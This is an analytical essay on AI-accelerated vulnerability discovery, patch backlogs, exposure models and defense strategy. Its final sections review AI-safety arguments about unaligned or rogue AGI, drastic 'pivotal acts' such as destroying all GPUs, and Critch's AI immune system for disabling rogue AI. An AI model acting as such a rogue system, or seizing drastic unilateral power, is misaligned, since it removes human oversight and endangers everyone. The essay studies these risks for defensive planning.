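Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws. Its developers find 1% of the remaining flaws each month, starting with 10, and can fix 12 a month, so no backlog forms. Then AI raises the discovery rate tenfold, to 10% a month, but only doubles repair capacity, to 24 flaws a month. The developers find 100 flaws in the first month, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. The backlog of found but unfixed flaws grows for more than a year, even though the developers find fewer flaws each month.

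Now suppose a new generation of models arrives after 12 months and can find another 1,000 flaws that the old models could not. The table also shows what happens if repair rises fivefold instead of doubling.

| Repairs per month | New model generation | Largest backlog | Backlog cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | None | 435 flaws, in month 14 | Month 42 |
| 24 | After 12 months | 1,090 flaws, in month 28 | Month 84 |
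| 60 | After 12 months | 250 flaws, in month 20 | Month 31 |

If the developers make 60 repairs a month, they clear the first backlog just before the new models arrive. If they make 24, 430 flaws are still unfixed at that point. If another 1,000 findable flaws appeared every year, the developers would need to fix about 83 a month to keep up, so at 24 a month the surge would continue indefinitely.

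The backlog becomes dangerous once attackers can find the same flaws. If attackers get an equally good model after five months, roughly the recent open-weight lag, developers who fix 24 flaws a month will have fixed 120 of the original 1,000, leaving 880. Even if developers could fix every flaw on the day they found it, 590 would remain undiscovered. With a short head start, developers therefore need to find flaws faster as well as fix them faster.

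Faster repair also shifts some of the backlog to computer owners, who have to install the fixes. With Lohn and Jackson's average installation time of 144 days, the average machine is missing about 47 fixes at any time for a program that gets 10 a month, 114 for one that gets 24, and 284 for one that gets 60.

### Can searchers ever run out of flaws?

The example assumes that a model finds a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, so it eventually finds nearly all of those it can find. Lohn and Jackson use a different curve, based on records of real searches. The number of flaws found per week after t weeks is

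R(t) = C · t^(−α)

C is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. Adding up the finds from week 1 to week T gives

S = C/(1 − α) · (T^(1 − α) − 1)

If α is above 1, T^(1 − α) shrinks toward zero and the total levels off at C/(α − 1). If α is below 1, the total keeps growing. (At exactly 1 it grows like a logarithm, which is slow but also has no limit.)

Lohn and Jackson cite α values of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers, programs that feed random variations of input to software until it crashes. α was about 0.4 for people who report flaws for rewards, taken as a group. The totals below use their estimates of C, about 6 flaws a week for the people and 85.5 for a fuzzer with an α of 3.

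| Searcher | α | Found in 1 year | Found in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| People seeking rewards | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| AI ten times as fast as the people | 0.4 | 416 | 1,687 |
| AI as fast as the people but more creative | 0.04 | 271 | 2,524 |

The fuzzer finds 36 flaws in its first 18 days and then almost nothing, but people keep finding others. So a program may still have plenty of flaws that a different tool can find after one tool stops finding them. The faster AI finds more flaws in the first year, which helps a developer who wants to clean up a program before release, but the more creative AI finds more in the long run. Lohn and Jackson worry that creative tools could keep finding new flaws for defenders to manage and attackers to exploit, without ever exhausting them.

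Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* takes the opposite view, that "the defects are finite" and developers will soon be able to find them all. Mozilla says Mythos Preview missed no category of flaw that people can find, and found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It takes this as a sign that future models won't uncover entirely new kinds of flaw. It adds that people designed Firefox in parts so that they could understand it, which limits how obscure its flaws can be.

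Lohn and Jackson concede that the number of flaws is finite, but the two sides disagree about whether discoveries will run out soon enough to matter. A program with 100,000 flaws and one with 2,000 could produce almost the same curve of discoveries for years. Developers also keep adding code, which can bring new flaws. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws could become harder to find as fast as models get better at finding them.

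### Glasswing's backlog

The best public record of such a backlog comes from Anthropic's search of open-source software, which it runs alongside Project Glasswing. The table compares the May count that Coopersmith recorded with the latest figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 (most serious candidates only) | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed |
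| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, and its count of patched flaws grew by about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new flaws were reported.

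Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. Its own figures suggest that repair is at least as slow, since more than 4,000 reported flaws had already passed that review or skipped it, either at the maintainers' request or by Anthropic's choice. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, 21 reports a day would leave only about 300 flaws waiting, but the average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched.

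Companies that repair their own code can go much faster than volunteer projects. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, about 100 a day. They didn't have to wait for volunteers or follow a disclosure process. Their flaws may also have been very different from those in volunteer projects, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast a volunteer project could go with the same tool.

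*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) questions the data. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings about five months into the project. The ledger marked 202 findings as fixed and another 245 as withdrawn, while the dashboard counted 421 as fixed. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Eighteen of the flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them, a problem that VulnCheck had also noticed in June.

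Some of this backlog comes from the definitions. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a "true positive" can be a duplicate or a bug that the maintainer won't fix. In November the company also lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates. The true backlog is therefore probably smaller and less dangerous than it appears from the totals. But Garrity's corrections reduce the number of useful finds more than they raise the number of fixes, and Garrity agrees that validation and repair still depend on people. "Patched" also means only that the maintainer has released a fix, which users must still install.

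### Did later models find fewer flaws in Firefox?

Firefox should come through a surge of attacks sooner than most programs because it has paid engineers and its updates reach most users within days. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mythos Preview then found 271, which Mozilla fixed in one release in April. That was about twelve times as many, although better tools for directing the models contributed to the increase.

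Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, even when they are rated high. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. In May, Mozilla still had not run out of flaws to find.

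OpenAI's models found more Firefox flaws in the fall. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with helping to find the 167 flaws that Mozilla fixed in late October. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that one model found 81 high-severity flaws. The two counts may overlap.

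Eighty-one is less than half of Mythos Preview's 180, as one would expect if Firefox were running out of serious flaws, but this is weak evidence. Nobody has published how much computing each search used or how much of the code it covered. Mozilla had also been scanning with other models in between, and its developers had been adding new code. Published totals don't help either, because Mozilla now issues separate notices for flaws it used to group together (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). A fair test would give each new model the same earlier version of Firefox and the same budget, and count only flaws that nobody had found before.

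The patching workload has not eased yet. Firefox's engineers spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Chrome fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) later described how Chrome's developers use AI to sort reports and write patches as well as to find flaws, so repair is speeding up too, at least for browsers.

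### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can avoid some of this work by making a kind of flaw impossible. After receiving several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's protections in the same way, Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing each case. Mythos Preview later tried that route many times and failed.

A safer programming language does this on a larger scale. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. The language Rust rejects most code that could cause them. Mozilla wrote in April that it couldn't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code in Rust, but rewriting is becoming much less work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

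Bun is a favorable case, because its own developers ran the project and could test the new version against the old one. Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. One flaw on Anthropic's list of findings let outsiders skip the login in the chat program Rocket.Chat and become administrators, and a memory-safe language would not have prevented it.

A machine-checked proof can cover more. A developer states a property that the program must have, and a computer checks every step of the proof that the program has it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. For some libraries, Claude had to fix bugs first. Such proofs used to take years of expert work; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

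A proof guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down. One of the 123 results shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, other kinds of program or logical mistakes. Developers also have to update the proof when they change the code.

Neither method helps a machine that never gets the new software. As jyn points out, a patched Linux system is no use to a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. If every device sold from now on were free of flaws, devices lasted 15 years, and owners replaced them at a steady rate, two thirds of the devices in use after five years would still be old ones. Attackers would meanwhile have much better models for finding flaws in the old devices, so the dangerous period for their owners could continue until all of those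 devices are gone.

### Did the surge begin in fall 2026?

Attacks rose in the fall, according to several accounts. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Neither article gives the number of attacks, and some of the campaigns the FBI described may not have breached their targets.

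Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is an increase from under 7 a day to 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The reports all came before the PHP2Shell fixes of October 21, so the rush that followed the fixes can't explain the increase.

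However, reports can rise faster than break-ins. If attackers break into one company that stores data for 300 clients, the regulator may receive 300 reports. Publicity about AI attacks can also lead companies to check their systems and discover older breaches. An almost eightfold rise is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the number of separate break-ins may have grown much less.

There is even less evidence about harm. Nobody has published a comparable series of financial losses, canceled operations or power cuts for the fall. Counting breach reports doesn't measure harm, because one report can concern ten customers or ten million. Most of the PaperCut break-ins never led to control of the victim's network, so a count of break-ins would have greatly overstated how many victims suffered the worst damage.

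The surge hypothesis may also be wrong about the cause of the rise. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. That sounds more like criminals using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses on a larger scale than exploiting many newly discovered flaws, and cleaner code would do little to stop criminals who log in with stolen passwords.

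Investigators could distinguish between the two explanations by recording how each attacker got in. If newly discovered flaws are driving the rise, their share of break-ins should grow, then fall first in programs, such as browsers, whose developers have done the most to find and fix flaws. If automation is driving it, old flaws and stolen passwords should account for the same share of break-ins as the total grows. Three months of data can't show whether attacks will later decline.

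## Which parameters decide the outcome, and who stays exposed?

Different people control the quantities that determine how many systems are protected when attacks surge, so it helps to vary them one at a time in the basic formula.

The starting case has a lead (L) of 165 days, roughly the midpoint of AISI's latest open-weight lag, and a fix that is ready on the first day (d = 0). The half-life (h) is 100 days and the uncovered floor (f) is 5%. About 35% of systems are then unprotected when attackers arrive.

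Halving the half-life or doubling the lead reduces this to about 15%. Both changes have the same effect because these quantities enter the formula only as (L − d)/h, the number of half-lives that defenders get before the attack.

A preparation delay makes doubling the lead more effective than halving the half-life. If the fix takes 60 days to write, 51% of systems are unprotected when the attack capability arrives. Doubling the lead lowers that share to 20%, but halving the half-life lowers it only to 27%, because owners can't install the fix before it is written.

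### What happens after attackers arrive?

Cumulative exposure separates the two improvements even without a preparation delay. The table gives it in days of complete exposure per machine.

| Change to the starting values | Unprotected on arrival | Total exposure if f = 0 | First-year exposure with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46 days | 58 days |
| Lead doubled to 330 days | 15% | 15 days | 31 days |
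| Half-life halved to 50 days | 15% | 7 days | 25 days |
| Preparation delay of 30 days | 42% | 57 days | 68 days |
| Floor halved to 2.5% | 34% | – | 50 days |
| Half-life cut to 20 days | 5.3% | 0.1 days | 18 days |

A longer lead doesn't shorten the remaining wait for machines that are still open when the attack begins, whereas a shorter half-life does.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) finds a similar difference in a model of attacks on AI systems. A defender and an attacker both search for a flaw. If the attacker finds it first, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it. The attacker sees the defender's discovery and repair rates before deciding how hard to search, and doesn't search at all if the product of those rates reaches a certain threshold.

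Suppose this product is a quarter of the threshold and repair takes ten days on average. The chance of compromise is then 50%, and the expected time compromised is five days. Doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate lowers the chance to 29%, but the expected time compromised falls further if the repair rate doubles, to 1.5 days rather than 2.9.

When deployment is fast, the floor accounts for nearly all the remaining exposure. With a half-life of 20 days, doubling the lead lowers the unprotected share only from 5.3% to 5.0%, while halving the floor cuts first-year exposure from 18 days to nine. With the original half-life of 100 days, halving the floor removes only about eight of the 58 days of exposure.

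These results agree with Lohn and Jackson's finding that installing patches faster helps more than writing them faster. Landolt and colleagues ranked patch testing and writing highest among the abilities they compared, but they didn't include installation speed.

### What if attackers learn to get past the defense?

The formula assumes that every system with the defense is safe. If the defense stops only a share E of attacks on those systems, the share of all attacks that would succeed is 1 − E · (1 − S), where S is the share of systems without the defense. With the starting values, 42% of all attacks would succeed if E is 90%.

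With the 20-day half-life, the same defense lets 15% of attacks succeed. If attackers adapt until it stops only 70% of attacks where it is deployed, 34% succeed. On the day of the attack, a weakened defense deployed quickly can therefore be little better than a perfect one deployed at the original speed.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this adaptation as a contest in which attackers spend on AI both to strengthen their attacks and to evade the defenses in place. In simplified notation, the odds of a breach are

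starting odds · A/(1 + E · I)

where A is the strength of the attack, I is the defender's investment and E is now the effectiveness of each unit of it. Suppose the chance of a breach would be 20% without the defense, and E · I is 4. The defense lowers the chance to about 5%. If attackers halve E, it rises to 8%, and the defender must double its investment to get back to 5%.

Attackers gain nothing from evasion when there is no defense to evade, so deploying a defense can make evasion worthwhile. A strong enough defense can make attacking unprofitable again. Bono's equations don't give the number of months these changes take and use no data from measured attacks, so they can't provide a decay rate for the basic formula.

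Defenders can offset some of the loss by sharing what they learn. An organization may have many entry points, such as email, websites and laptops, and a fixed number of analysts to watch them. In Bono's model, attackers' advantage at the outset grows in proportion to

N/(1 + γ(N − 1))

where N is the number of entry points and γ is how much a warning at one helps at the others. With ten entry points, the advantage is ten times as large as with one if warnings don't help elsewhere. It is 3.6 times as large if γ is 0.2, and no larger at all if γ is 1.

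A correct patch doesn't wear out in this way, because it removes the flaw. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares removing a flaw permanently with running detection that has to keep up with attackers. If the need for detection grows at rate g and the defender discounts future costs at rate r, the total cost of detection is the initial annual cost divided by r − g. With a discount rate of 10%, the total is 20 times the initial annual cost at 5% growth and 100 times at 9% growth, and no finite budget is enough if growth is 10% or more.

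That calculation assumes the price of detection stays constant. But AI is also getting cheaper for defenders, and if the price of detection falls as fast as the need for it grows, annual spending stays level. Removal can also be a recurring expense. When better attackers keep opening up new weaknesses, defenders have to keep removing them, and in Nagaraj and Lee's model the cost advantage of prevention then stops growing.

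Repairs also effectively last longer if they cover related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing eventually covers any finite set of attacks, provided each attack remains discoverable, repairs work and later updates don't undo the repairs. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each test tries one at random. If each repair fixes only one attack, fixing them all takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the attacks belong to 50 equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, the average falls to about 225.

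### Where do attackers go instead?

A defense can also divert attackers to another target. In Bono's account, attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, which may not be the weakest. Suppose an attack on a bank has a 2% chance of yielding $10 million, and an attack on a clinic has a 40% chance of yielding $100,000. The expected value is $200,000 for the bank and $40,000 for the clinic. If the bank reduces the chance of a successful attack to 0.3%, its expected value falls to $30,000, and the clinic becomes the better target even though its own defenses haven't changed.

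Bono argues that organizations therefore spend too much on their own protection, some of which only redirects attacks, and too little on shared warnings. Bono makes this argument on economic grounds and doesn't derive it from the formal model. It also assumes that attackers have to choose between targets. An attacker with hundreds of AI agents may be able to attack both the bank and the clinic, and then the bank's defense diverts less harm to the clinic.

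Attackers can also switch to different flaws. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, by Jiang, Oo and colleagues, simulates organizations that can patch only some of their flaws at a time. They either start with flaws that attackers are known to have exploited or follow a severity score published with each flaw. The attacker sees which rule they use and decides which exploits are worth developing.

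At one intermediate exploit cost, patching known exploited flaws first was better than following the score by 3.0% of the original loss if the attacker's behavior did not change with the rule. Once the attacker responded, following the score was better by 4.7%. The ranking reversed when the attacker believed about 43% of organizations had adopted the new rule. Under the score rule, the attacker developed fewer exploits but kept the more damaging ones, which offset about half of the benefit.

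The reversal occurred at only three of the 21 exploit costs tested. The broader pattern may matter more for AI. Following the score worked better when exploits were cheap and scores were accurate, while starting with flaws already known to be exploited worked better when exploits were expensive. Cheaper exploits could therefore weaken the case for waiting to patch until attacks begin. But Jiang and colleagues invented the costs and scores, so their percentages aren't forecasts of how real patching policies would perform.

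### Who stays exposed?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

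A business without a two-week policy may still patch eventually, so these figures include slow owners as well as the floor of machines that are never patched. Slow owners can account for most of the exposure even if they all patch in the end. Suppose 70% of machines have a patching half-life of 50 days, the other 30% have one of 400 days, and there is no floor. With the 165-day lead, 30% of all machines are unprotected when the attack capability arrives, and three quarters of those belong to the slow group.

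| Improvement | Unprotected on arrival | Total exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 135 days |
| Fast group patches twice as fast | 23% | 130 days |
| Slow group patches twice as fast | 24% | 54 days |

Helping the fast group leaves a slightly smaller share unprotected on the first day, but helping the slow group prevents about 16 times as much exposure over the whole period.

Murphy and Stone think that spending little on security may have been a reasonable choice. Attacks required skilled people, vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers, and the police caught some of those attackers. Most weak organizations escaped notice. AI can weaken each of these protections by doing the skilled work, helping beginners, finding targets and removing the personal habits that investigators use to identify an attacker. An organization can therefore become more exposed without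 its own security getting any worse.

The PaperCut campaign, in which one attacker reached hundreds of organizations, fits this account. But Murphy and Stone support their argument with surveys and past cases and don't measure how much AI has increased attacks on trailing-edge organizations.

Their main case is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had a security department and regular audits. In March 2017 it learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a component for building websites. It patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on May 13 and stole records on about 148 million people. Equifax didn't notice the attack until late July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory, but Equifax had not carried out the recommendations.

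Some owners can't fix their vulnerable systems on their own. After the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public in 2014, users of industrial controllers and firewalls had to wait for the manufacturers to update their products, and users whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got a fix.

Murphy and Stone recommend that organizations give one executive the authority to make security changes, catalog all their systems, and measure how long critical patches take to reach every machine. Organizations should also consider suppliers' security records before buying, and use AI to review their own code. AI could also help with the catalog, and might have found Equifax's forgotten application, but someone would have to adapt the tool to each company's systems.

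Waiting for an attack before investing is risky. If many organizations are attacked at once, they will all try to hire from the same small pool of specialists. Equifax had spent two years on a modernization plan before its breach and still hadn't met several key goals.

### When does one owner's exposure endanger others?

An unpatched hobby website may harm only its owner, but the risk extends to other people when an organization holds their data, provides an essential service or connects to other networks. The people whose records Equifax lost had no control over its patching. Equifax paid at least $380 million to compensate them, or about $2.60 per person. After criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, drivers across the American South rushed to buy gasoline.

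Suppose a breach would cost a company $1 million and everyone else $9 million. A $100,000 improvement that lowers the chance of a breach by five percentage points saves the company $50,000 on average, so the company has no financial reason to buy it, even though the average saving for the company and everyone else combined is $500,000. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms underinvest in prevention in proportion to how much they endanger their neighbors.

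Suppose each infected machine would infect five others if none were protected. If the 5% of machines that stay unprotected are scattered, each infection produces only 0.25 more on average, and the outbreak dies out. But if half of those five attempts stay within a neglected network where 60% of machines are unprotected, each infection there produces 1.5 more, and the outbreak grows.

Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue a company that loses their data after failing to meet minimum security standards. They concede that this would influence large companies more than small ones, which may not know about the risk or be able to pay. They propose subsidized audits and security services for small organizations. Governments could also fund tools that make patching easier for everyone.

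Others can reduce how many patches these organizations need. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that AI developers work with small, trusted groups of "keystone defenders," which would use AI to find flaws before releasing their software. A hospital with two IT staff doesn't have to patch a flaw that a keystone defender removed before release.

| Parameter | Effect | Quality of measurements | Who can change it |
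|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (L) | Gives defenders more half-lives before attacks begin | Fair for open-weight models, poor for theft and state programs | AI developers, governments, forecasters |
| Preparation delay (d) | Uses up lead time day for day | Good for many software fixes, poor for new kinds of defense | Software developers and their funders |
| Half-life (h) | Determines both exposure on arrival and how long it lasts | Good for scanned computers, poor for medical and industrial devices | Owners, hosting companies, makers of automatic updates |
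| Uncovered floor (f) | Limits coverage however long the lead | Poor, because short studies confuse slow owners with those who never patch | Owners, manufacturers, governments that set standards or pay for help |
| Effectiveness (E) | Determines how much protection coverage provides | Poor for filters and detection, whose makers publish few failure rates | Makers and operators of the defense |
| Decay as attackers adapt | Lowers effectiveness after deployment | Very poor, with models but no general rate | Defenders who share warnings or remove flaws permanently |
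| Attackers' choice of target | Moves harm between owners and between flaws | Very poor, because most attackers hide their plans | Owners acting together, police, agencies that set patching priorities |

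## What should be sped up or slowed down, and can gradual defense suffice?

There are serious proposals for protecting more systems before attackers arrive by delaying the attackers, installing defenses faster, or leaving fewer systems that need a last-minute defense. All three strategies rely on gradual improvement, which some AI safety researchers think will fail against the most capable future AI systems.

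### Lengthening the lead: Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to bring this about. One of its five principles concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

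Without such a rule, a new model can start work on its successor the day it is finished, and the successor can do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. Safety and security work is exempt, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Competition probably explains why its wait is much shorter than the proposed one. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

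In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates how long these waits would delay more capable AI. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The median estimate is a delay of about two months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. With the 14-day version, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this causes a delay of only two or three days because other research continues. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

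Critics want much more than a 14-day wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls it hopelessly inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Six waits would add up to 84 days at most. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

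### Would 60 to 90 days be enough to patch?

Amodei's wait restricts how a developer uses its new model in its own research. He did not design it as time for patching, and the developer could still sell the model to the public during those days. Comparing the wait with measured patching speeds still shows how much a delay of that length could achieve if it did hold attackers back. The table assumes that a fix is ready on the first day, that the number of unpatched systems halves at regular intervals, and that every owner eventually installs the fix.

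| Half-life | Patched in 14 days | In 60 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (Chrome, 2009) | 96% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 18 days (Windows computers, Follina flaw) | 42% | 90% | 97% |
| 100 days (Lohn and Jackson's model) | 9% | 34% | 46% |
| 232 days (Cisco network equipment) | 4% | 16% | 24% |

Sixty days would be plenty for browsers but would leave most network equipment open.

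The benefit to defenders is that later models are delayed. This gives them more time for defenses they can start without those models, such as replacing old equipment, but it doesn't help them patch flaws that nobody can find until the models exist.

A slowdown can shorten defenders' lead if only the leading developers slow down. Suppose American companies reach some hacking ability 60 days later than they otherwise would, but the developer of an open-weight model still reaches it on its original date. Defenders then start 60 days later, and their lead shrinks from 165 days to 105. With a 100-day half-life and a 5% floor, the share of systems unprotected when attackers arrive rises from 35% to 51%. The true effect would probably be smaller, because followers who learn by copying American models would slow down too. The risk is still a reason to coordinate a slowdown with other countries,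 and Amodei wants both talks with China and continued export controls on chips.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This step is closer to a patching window because it directly keeps those models from attackers.

### Faster installation, and less to defend

UPGRADE, a US program to create patching tools for hospitals, is a good example of an effort to shorten deployment. The government announced it in May 2024 as an investment of more than $50 million. Hospitals put off patches partly because a faulty one could stop equipment that patients depend on. The program, run by the health research agency ARPA-H, pays teams to build simulated copies of hospital equipment, test fixes on them and then install the fixes with little interruption. It aims to install fixes within days of finding a flaw. If that worked everywhere,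 nearly all the remaining exposure would come from devices that can't be patched.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration," or d/acc, meaning faster work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, preferably without putting one authority in charge. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease outbreaks, secure hardware, and software with machine-checked proofs. This broader proposal could reduce how much people must defend at short notice.

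Many of these defenses work even if no one knows the particular attack in advance. Air filters remove new viruses as well as old ones, and code without memory errors needs no patches for them. Defenders can therefore start years before a new capability appears, instead of during the few months before it spreads. Making half of all systems immune in advance would halve the unprotected share on every later date, however short the lead.

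Installing these defenses takes a long time, though. Buildings need new ventilation, and owners replace hardware only when it wears out. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* is optimistic because it argues that the world already favors defense. Buterin was less sure that defense would be ready in time. In 2025 he suggested developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years in an emergency, which would give defenders more time.

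### The case for one decisive act

An older argument in AI strategy holds that gradual measures like these can't be enough. It concerns the danger that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, will pursue goals its makers never intended. Alignment is the work of preventing that. A pivotal act is a drastic step by one actor that ends the dangerous period, while a pivotal process ends it through many actors. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* defends a narrow use of "pivotal act", which excludes a good patching program, because almost any useful project can otherwise be described as a contribution to safety.

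Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues in steps:

1. An unaligned AI above some level of ability kills everyone, so developers must succeed on the first critical try. Tests on weaker systems may not reveal the problems of stronger ones.
2. Computing power and knowledge keep spreading. Two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too.
3. Building a weak, safe AI doesn't help, because another company may build a dangerous one six months later.
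4. Somebody therefore has to use a powerful AI to stop all the others, and any AI able to do that is itself dangerous.

Yudkowsky's example of such an act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He doesn't recommend it, but uses it to give a rough idea of how much power such an act would take.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked in 2022 what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs if some people had built safe ones. He worries that the safe ones would be at a disadvantage because their owners obey laws, need other people's consent and may not trust their own AI enough to let it act quickly. A rogue system has none of these limits. It may also be easier to destroy than to protect. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* cites Byrnes as reaching a similar conclusion and points out that setting off an explosion is easier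 than stopping one. On this view, having the better AI offers little protection unless its owners are willing and permitted to use it for defense.

### The case for many actors

Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak, safe act would suffice, but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that a laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals by force will frighten them into racing to act first. It will also have to hire people willing to violate others' property and national borders, and these recruits may turn on each other or on their employer. Critch thinks companies should instead show governments and other outsiders what their AI can do as new abilities appear, so that these outsiders help regulate it.

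*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) describes an "AI immune system," in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built parts of it. The process could proceed piece by piece and cause less alarm.

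In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. Another reader asked what an American system should do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. These are fair objections. Spreading a plan across many actors doesn't remove the coercion, though it gives more people a chance to refuse or correct the plan.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which one mine could kill all the runners. Careful developers have to stay far enough ahead that reckless ones can't overpower them, without moving so fast that they cause the disaster themselves. He hoped careful developers would share safety methods, guard their models, avoid races, help governments monitor dangerous projects, and use AI for defense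 once they had good reason to think it safe. Such AI could find and patch flaws before a rogue system exploited them.

This goes beyond gradual patching, because Karnofsky also expected that governments might have to take drastic action to stop a dangerous project. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he gave the overall outcome roughly even odds, even if humanity stays reckless.

Only Yudkowsky puts rough numbers on the lead. The other entries in this table are inferred from what each argument needs.

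| | Lead | Speed of defense | Tolerable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Six months to two years | Too slow unless one act stops everybody | None |
| Byrnes | Of little use if careful owners hold back | Slowed by law, consent and distrust | Very few |
| Critch | Long enough for states and companies to act in turn | Piece by piece | Some, while the process is incomplete |
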